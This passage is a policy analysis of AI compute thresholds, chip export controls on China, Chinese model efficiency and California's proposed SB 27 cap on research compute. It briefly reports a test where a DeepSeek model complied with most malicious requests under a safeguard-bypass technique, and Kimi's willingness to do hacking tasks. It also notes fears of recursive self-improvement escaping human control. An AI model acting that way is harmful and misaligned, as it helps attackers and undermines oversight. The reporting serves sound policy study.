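The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, the Commission should consider factors such as the model's training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

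The EU threshold mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the provider has to show that the model is not among the most advanced. Below that level, the Commission has to show that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. This makes a large difference to the AI Office, which has few staff. The Commission can in principle designate capable models that take little compute, but the office has to notice them first.

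### What counts as training compute

The Act counts operations across all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. This is broader than the pre-training total that Heim and Koessler recommended, and it has proved more suitable as post-training has become more important.

The Commission counts the operations used to generate synthetic data that a developer keeps private, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and the developer trains on the best 10, the operations for all 100 count. This matters for reasoning models, whose developers generate large numbers of attempts and keep only the successful ones.

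Several other costs don't count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- research experiments whose only product is what the researchers learned
- training the stronger "parent" model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during post-training

The distillation rule can keep a capable model well below the threshold. Suppose a company uses a 405-billion-parameter model, the size of Meta's largest Llama, to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training text. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all of which counts. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, adds 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the parent model. If the company published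 the generated text, the total that counts would fall to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule leaves out the parent model's compute because a developer may distil one large model into ten small ones, and adding the parent's compute to each would put all ten above the threshold, however weak they were. But this exclusion also means the official total can be a poor guide to how much compute went into a model's abilities.

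Providers may choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵. This margin of error is small compared with the effect of the distillation rule or the growth of the largest runs.

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost well over $10 million. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission concedes that few current modifications meet the threshold. It set the threshold relative to the original compute because adding a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model.

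If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. A third of Grok 4's training compute would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company modifying a model of that size would face a threshold 50 times lower if the developer had kept the number secret and the company couldn't estimate it.

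The relative test also has a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each added 30% to the compute of the version they received, together they would more than double the total, but none would pass the one-third threshold. The Commission calls the test indicative and assesses cases individually, so it could still intervene, but none of the three would have a clear duty to report itself.

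### A European figure from 2023

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations dates from 2023, when it was about half the compute used to train GPT-4. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described it as a way to capture the most advanced models, then made by a handful of companies, and estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros. Grok 4 has since been trained with about 50 times the threshold compute.

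Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports that more than 30 models were above the threshold in May 2026 and credits the count to Epoch AI. The figure is second-hand, and other posts on the same site give 12. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. Public counts are also likely to be incomplete because developers often don't disclose their training compute.

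The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so by delegated act, which lets it change the number without reopening the whole law. The Act sets no review date and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled experts from around the world to study how to classify models, and the European Commission (2025) lists six resulting reports. In one, Erben and colleagues proposed adjusting the compute threshold through regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another, which suggested using the number of people who use a model. A model of moderate ability can do a lot of damage if hundreds of millions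 of people rely on it, and training compute doesn't measure how many people do.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were also pressing for a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, it still had not committed to an update.

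The EU amended the AI Act that spring but did not change the compute threshold. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still had the threshold at 10²⁵ in late November 2026, nearly four months after the AI Office gained the power to fine providers.

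The delay is partly justified because developers plan large runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply, and because the exception for less advanced models already provides some relief. But each exception requires a separate argument and decision. With 30 or more models above the threshold, a small office could spend much of its time on old or mediocre ones.

### The American line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first government measure to use a compute threshold. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The biological threshold was lower because of concern that a small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. Developers had to tell the government about planned runs, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share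 the results of safety tests. A separate rule covered large computing clusters, with capacity measured in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also relied on a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have treated a covered model as new if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, this is close to the European Commission's one-third rule, but the amount was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share of the original compute as models grew.

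California later enacted a narrower law, SB 53. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest rules apply only to developers that also have at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold, a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and a clause covering distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost test and the distillation clause with California's wording. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which also combines a compute threshold with a test of company size.

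The old New York cost test shows how quickly falling compute prices can change which models a dollar threshold covers. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs at least roughly $100 million, so the two tests would have covered nearly the same models. If the price of compute halved, a developer could train a model of that size for $50 million and fall below the cost threshold. If prices kept falling, the cost test would have exempted larger models every year.

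### What a revenue test adds

A company's revenue reflects how widely people use its products and how easily it can pay for safety work, and it doesn't fall when the company's engineers find a more efficient training method. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then replaced it with an equally capable distilled model that took 5 × 10²⁵. The developer would fall below the American compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but would have the same customers and the same ability to cause harm. A revenue test would still cover it, and would also cover a company that made progress by running an older model with far more inference compute.

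The state laws don't get this benefit, because a developer's revenue matters only once it has met the compute test. The revenue test only exempts companies with less revenue from the strictest rules. Some of these companies may not be small in any way that matters for safety, since a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only a small part of that money.

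The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large frontier AI companies as entities instead of listing the characteristics of dangerous models. American law already takes this approach in insurance and financial services, where risky products change quickly. A regulator could then examine how a company handles internal models, distillation and research experiments without deciding whether each model meets a regulatory threshold. The proposal still needs a rule for choosing the companies, and a revenue threshold alone would cover many that train no AI. Spending on AI research and development would be a better test because it would also cover well-funded laboratories with no sales.

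The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a 10²⁵ threshold would reach ordinary startups. The cost figures partly support him, since a well-funded startup can afford a training run of that size. But most startups build products on other companies' models rather than train one this large, and even those that fine-tune extensively would rarely come near the European threshold for modified models. Experiments and staff also make the full cost of developing a model several times that of the final run. Sacks's objection will get stronger as compute gets cheaper, but it better supports adding a company-size test to the 10²⁵ threshold than setting the threshold at 10²⁶.

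### Federal proposals in 2026

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes several proposals made within a few days in early June 2026: a White House executive order on advanced AI, a blueprint from OpenAI the next day, and the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bipartisan draft would add a federal definition of the most capable models to those in state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope look minor but have often held up legislation.

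The FRONTIER Act divides developers into tiers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, frontier developers of any size would have to publish a report on each new frontier model. A large developer would also need an outside auditor to certify that it follows its own published safety framework. A licensed verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer's safety practices are good enough.

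These tiers use company size better than a single exemption would. A small laboratory that trains a frontier model would still have to disclose it, so the government would know the model exists, but the expensive audits would fall on companies that can pay for them. The middle tier is the weakest part, because an auditor who checks only whether a company keeps its promises can certify one that promised very little.

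A blueprint from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, would cover developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model or have started a training run of that size. Because unfinished runs count, the government could act before a model exists, which is the main advantage of basing a threshold on compute rather than test results. The blueprint is meant for a handful of well-resourced developers, and would let the government go to court to block a system if other measures failed.

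### Efficient models below the line

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in late 2023 takes about 4 × 10²³ in late 2026. A developer could now match the models that worried European lawmakers with a training run costing less than $1 million.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that the largest developers usually reach a new capability first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that this gives others time to learn about the capability and prepare defences before it spreads. For example, if a large model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, companies can use it to repair their systems before small developers catch up. A small developer's model may then be less dangerous than the large one was when it appeared.

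This is a good reply for hacking, where defenders can use the same tool. It is much weaker for biological weapons, since learning sooner how to make a pathogen doesn't produce a vaccine or a stockpile of masks. It also fails if a developer with little compute discovers a better method and reaches a new capability first. For these cases, the law needs either to let regulators designate smaller models, as in Europe, or to set a lower compute threshold for models trained on particular kinds of data, as the 2023 executive order did.

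### Old models above the line

The opposite complaint is that a fixed threshold eventually covers models that are not advanced. Heim and Koessler expect that as compute gets cheaper, such a threshold will apply to more developers with few resources and make oversight more expensive.

Much of this is easy to fix. If several years of use have shown a regulator that models of a certain size and type pose little risk, it can exempt the whole group instead of deciding on each model. The harder cases are models that are no longer advanced but are still dangerous. A biological capability that was alarming in 2025 doesn't become safe when a newer model has a better one. But under the European definition, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class only while its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. A provider could therefore ask for an exemption because its rivals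 had moved ahead, even if its own model was no safer.

### Distillation and inference compute

A distilled model inherits abilities from a parent model whose training compute may not count toward the threshold. This matters least when the parent was itself above the threshold and the same company made both models, because that company has already assessed the parent's risks. But another company can train a smaller model on the parent's outputs and obtain many of the same abilities without adding the parent's safeguards. If it publishes the parameters, users can download the model. New York's original distillation clause addressed this problem, and the states now have no direct substitute for it.

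Compute used at inference is harder to include in a threshold than training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier (2025)* criticizes nearly every major AI regulation for assuming that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities. AISI's results support this criticism, because a larger token budget produced a sevenfold gain in the models' time horizon with no change in their training compute.

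Adding inference compute to the legal total wouldn't solve this, because the total for a widely used chatbot would mainly measure its popularity. The compute a model can use on one difficult task is more relevant to danger, but users often choose that amount after release. The European rules handle part of the problem by making providers assess risks throughout a model's life, including risks from new ways of running it that make it much more capable. This duty applies only to models that are above the threshold or designated by the Commission.

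All of these totals depend on honest reporting. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from November that asks the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their compute use and test results. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on the providers' own declarations. Cloud companies' records could confirm how many chips a developer used and for how long, but distinguishing a final run from an experiment would still require access to the developer's own records.

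### Fixed, rising, relative and capability-based lines

Whether lawmakers should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, while larger training runs are a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the most advanced models. The AI Act contains both ideas, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but its Recital 111 lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons to adjust the threshold. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold should also depend on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand an attack.

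The table starts from 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 and applies different rules to it for three years.

| Rule | Line in late 2026 (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁵ | Covers current frontier models and many older or weaker ones |
| Rises fourfold a year, with the largest runs | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | Covers no model in Epoch AI's public records as of September 2026 |
| Falls threefold a year, with better algorithms | 3.7 × 10²³ | Covers runs costing less than $1 million |
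| One-tenth of the largest known run | 5 × 10²⁵ | Covers models within a factor of ten of Grok 4 |

A rising threshold is the most worrying option. Fourfold growth described past training runs well when lawmakers chose 10²⁵ FLOP, but the largest publicly known run has not grown since July 2025. An automatic increase would have put the threshold above every known model even as models became more capable. A falling threshold would track dangerous abilities more closely, but it would soon cover university groups and approach the 10²³ FLOP at which the EU starts to consider a model general-purpose.

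A relative threshold adapts to what developers do, but they can't calculate it on their own because they don't know how large their rivals' training runs are. It would also rise after one company trained an exceptionally large model, exempting other companies whose models had not changed.

A capability threshold comes closest to what lawmakers care about. But a developer learns what a model can do only during or after training, and the result depends on the token budget and the quality of the tests. Developers might also prefer not to test thoroughly. These problems are a good reason to keep compute as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest. Capability tests could also bring smaller models under regulation, and user counts could do the same for widely used models after release.

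The European Commission is unusually well placed to set a relative threshold, because providers above 10²⁵ FLOP already have to report their compute totals to it. It could use these confidential figures to set the threshold each year and publish it several months before it takes effect. Developers would then know the rule before they planned a run, without learning anything about a particular rival. The notification duty would have to stay at 10²⁵ so that the Commission kept receiving the figures, but the more expensive duties could start at the higher threshold. Changing the threshold by delegated act would probably not be enough to separate these duties from notification, because the present Act attaches both to the same presumption.

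## Chip export controls on China and the efficiency of Chinese models

Compute thresholds bind only developers that a government can fine or take to court. The United States instead tries to slow developers in China by restricting their supply of chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time the government's default was to refuse. The policy is based on the assumption that a developer short of chips will stay well behind the frontier. Chinese models have since come within months of the best American ones, and people disagree about whether this shows that the assumption was wrong or that the controls have too many gaps.

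### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, rates chips by total processing performance. This is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score.

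The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had slower links to other chips, so the rule didn't cover it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed condition, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated at about a seventh of the H100's speed but had faster memory. That made it poor for training but good for inference, where a chip often spends more time reading parameters from memory than calculating.

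Other controls are meant to stop China from making its own substitutes. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. China also can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, so its factories must use older machines that need more steps for the same pattern and waste more chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, lists the servicing of these older machines as a remaining gap in the controls.

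Licence requirements for chip exports depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences.

### Permitted sales and rented chips

The rules have both tightened and loosened. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and put export controls on the parameters of some closed American models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*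 (2026). The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by committing the agency to review applications for such chips case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

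A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In 90 days, 100,000 H200s can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than half the compute used to train Grok 4. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping to China altogether. Its interim chief executive gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

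Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, because export law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to change this, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. BIS then issued its own rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million in total processing performance. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers, and formally removes most of the 2025 framework.

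The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by splitting one large run between them. Inference doesn't require linked sites, though, so a company could perhaps serve customers from many separate data centres that each stay under the limit.

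### Smuggling

Some chips reach China without a licence. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, those servers would hold 40,000 to 67,000 chips. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total number of unlicensed chips reaching China.

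EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are requesting records on a Singapore investigation involving Nvidia chips to find out whether American officials mishandled it. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he now believed that smuggling was happening and described a vast supply chain with "sources of leakages", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Lawmakers of both parties criticised Huang and questioned whether Nvidia's leaders had complied with the export controls, then fast-tracked a package of new ones, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

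### How a shortage of chips slows a developer

A developer that can't buy new chips has to use more old ones for the same number of operations, and pay for the extra electricity and networking. This cost grows with each generation of chips that only its rivals can buy. The chip shortage also slows the discovery of better methods by limiting experiments, which take most of a developer's research compute. And it limits how many customers the developer can serve, which leaves less revenue for the next cluster.

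In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre (2024) estimated the first of these effects. By 2027, a developer limited to older, export-compliant chips would pay roughly ten times as much for a training run as one with the latest chips, which would quickly price the restricted developer out of frontier development. Yet Scharre expected any particular capability to reach restricted developers only two to three years late.

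Better algorithms can let a restricted developer reach last year's capabilities fairly soon, even as the cost of matching this year's increasingly exceeds what it can afford. Scharre estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight to nine months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute could match the rival's current capabilities in about 28 months, after a little over three halvings. Ho, Denain and colleagues later estimated that the requirement fell sixfold each year, which would shorten the delay to about 15 months.

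Scharre's projection of a tenfold penalty assumed that the export limits would stay as they were in 2024 and work perfectly, and the projection of a short delay assumed that new algorithms would remain widely available. The US government has since changed the limits repeatedly, smugglers have evaded them, and American companies now publish less about their methods. The size of the gap in 2026 is therefore a poor test of the forecast.

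### DeepSeek-V3: what 2.8 million chip-hours bought

The best-known evidence against the controls is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s and cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3 model on most benchmarks.

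| | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 30.8 million (H100) | 2.8 million (H800) |

Nearly all of the difference in compute comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only eight of them, plus a separate one that processes every token. V3 therefore used about one-eleventh as many parameters per token as Llama, and was trained on almost the same amount of text.

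This design is hard to run efficiently because the experts are on different chips, and the H800's slower links made it harder. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, so the rest could keep calculating. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the other chips have to wait, so the training program continually adjusted the routing to even out the load.

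DeepSeek used three other methods to save compute or memory. It did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers and kept higher precision for the sensitive steps. It compressed the data that attention stores about earlier tokens, which lets a chip serve more users at once. It also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of one, so the model learned more from the same text.

By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, each H800 performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, slightly fewer than Meta reported for each H100 with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's engineering thus made its weaker cluster nearly as productive per chip as Meta's, and its mixture-of-experts design made the run cheap.

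The $5.6 million covers only the run that produced V3. According to the technical report, it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and is calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the chips by the hour. Denain and Wu found that such runs took 10% to 23% of research compute spending at three other companies. If the same was true at DeepSeek, its full research compute bill was roughly $25 million to $58 million.

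Even the low figure for the final run was close to what existing trends predicted. GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, six times as much as V3. The compute required therefore fell about 2.8-fold a year, close to the 3-fold rate of algorithmic progress estimated before V3 existed. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the true rate was somewhat higher, but one could still have expected a company with good engineers to build such a model at about that time.

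V3 is also weak evidence about the later controls, because DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to be legal under the 2022 rule. The 2023 rule blocked further H800 exports to China, but DeepSeek could keep using the ones already there.

### How far behind Chinese models are in 2026

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, has made the most careful measurement of the gap. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and found it about 8 months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). It used the same kind of statistical model as Ho, Denain and colleagues, fitted to the scores of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks.

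DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. They differ from CAISI's results largely because of the choice of tests. V4 was within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 32% to 71% on hacking tasks. CAISI works for a government with an interest in the answer, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and developers can't train for private tests. However, it capped the hacking and program-rewriting tests at 1 million tokens, and a higher limit might have widened or narrowed the gap.

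Published percentages make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance shortfall at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. These percentages tend to shrink as both countries' models approach full marks on the same tests, even if one country's models stay months behind the other's.

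Several Chinese companies are now close to the frontier, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba (Chan and Castillo, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*, 2026). Moonshot has improved especially fast. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index, three points behind the leader (Park, *Chinese AI Hot on the Heels of the US*, 2026, in Korean).

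In December, AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic had released a successor to Mythos 5 a month earlier, so Moonshot may not have reached the frontier. But the eight-month lag estimated in the spring is probably too long for hacking now.

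Chinese chipmakers have not caught up in the same way. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. James says domestic chips have cornered the Chinese market, but when imports are scarce they could do that and still fall far short of what Chinese developers need.

### Are the controls failing?

Some argue that the chip shortage taught Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. DW describes Chinese developers as turning to open models built on "good enough" technology because they couldn't get the best chips. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts their lean methods with American companies' heavy spending on compute. If efficient methods can make up for scarce chips, the controls impose costs on American chipmakers, give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and delay China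 only briefly.

Anthropic replies that efficiency gains let developers do more with their compute but don't replace it. An American developer can also read about V3's methods and apply them to far more chips. Finding such methods takes experiments, which require compute, so the side with more compute should find more of them. This is a good answer if the controls are meant to preserve a lead, but a weaker one if they are meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, since better methods also reduce the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities.

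Anthropic attributes much of the catching up to chips and models that the controls were supposed to keep from Chinese companies. It cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. It also says Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for training. A House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report similarly concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way.

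Distillation suits a developer with few chips because another developer has already used the compute needed to discover how to produce good answers. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens in 2025, so a billion tokens of answers would have cost $75,000. Training on those answers still takes compute, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to make distillation harder too.

Anthropic competes with these companies and sells the models they allegedly copy, so it benefits from the policies it recommends. Neither Anthropic nor the committee gives a measurement of how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. Anthropic's argument is also somewhat inconsistent. It calls the controls "incredibly successful", but if the leading Chinese models depend on smuggled and rented chips, the controls have so far failed to keep those chips from the developers that matter most.

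The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence that compute still limits them. They would have little reason to rent data centres abroad or pay smugglers if efficient methods were enough. Anthropic also reports that executives at top Chinese laboratories call the shortage of compute a main obstacle and blame export controls for it. Efficiency, imported chips and distillation have together kept the gap to months. Cutting off imported chips and distillation would probably widen it, but nobody has tried this for long enough to know by how much.

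Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much AI compute as China, and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. A rough calculation suggests that the compute advantage alone would provide only about the low end of that range. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year. At that rate, if both sides had equally good algorithms, an elevenfold advantage would give the United States a lead of about 12 and a half months. A 24-month lead would require a hundredfold advantage in effective compute, so American companies would also need algorithms about nine times as efficient as China's and would have to keep them secret. If effective compute grows twentyfold a year, the lead from an elevenfold advantage shrinks to less than 10 months.

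### Spending a lead on caution

Anthropic argues that a close race leads companies to release models sooner and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers do less safety work. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

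A lead gives developers time for extra tests, but they can use that time only once. If American developers are 8 months ahead and all of them spend 3 months on extra tests, their lead falls to 5 months, and they can't regain the other 3 unless they later improve faster than their rivals. Keeping a model private during the tests helps protect the lead, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query.

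The larger difficulty is that American companies also race each other. A company that delays a release for safety reasons may stay ahead of every Chinese developer but lose customers to an American competitor. Export controls don't reduce this competition, so a national lead would make companies more cautious only if domestic law or an agreement between them required it. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American advantage is large. That may be right, but a country that is far behind also has a reason to reject limits that would keep it there.

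An American lead in AI is useful for less time when Chinese developers release their models' parameters. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos and monitors requests, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42. Once a model like this is public, safeguards on an equally capable American model no longer keep the capability from criminals. Chip controls don't help much then either, because running a few copies of a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

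The lead is then the time defenders have to prepare, and in software they can use it well. After Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Early warning helps less against biological weapons. According to Huxiu's summary of the CNAS report *Red Lines* (2026), DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, above a human average of 22.6%.

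Scharre recommended in 2024 that governments combine chip controls with export controls on some trained models. The 2025 framework applied model controls only to closed American models, and BIS has now withdrawn it. No American export rule can stop a Chinese company from publishing its own models' parameters. A more modest 2026 proposal from CNAS would have the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, so that defenders quickly learn what attackers have gained.

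Chinese companies may also publish less. Anthropic says they seem to be keeping their best models proprietary, while the House committee describes open release as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the committee's view better. But the committee also says Chinese developers have begun trying to make money from their models, which could give them a reason to keep the next ones closed.

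## A proposed cap on research compute: California's SB 27

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Unlike export controls, which limit how many chips a foreign developer can get, the bill would limit what the largest American developers may do with the chips they already have. It would cap the share of compute they spend on building better AI, and make them wait before using a new model in their own research. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

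Becker's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the work of building their successors. He fears that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to control, and said "we have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back", according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the same press conference, gave competition as another reason for the bill. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, he said companies are skipping basic safety practices because none will risk falling behind. A legal limit would slow all the leading American companies at once.

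### What the bill requires

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's provisions in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They write for the AI Futures Project, which supports the bill and has advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors. The other sponsors are the advocacy group Encode AI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

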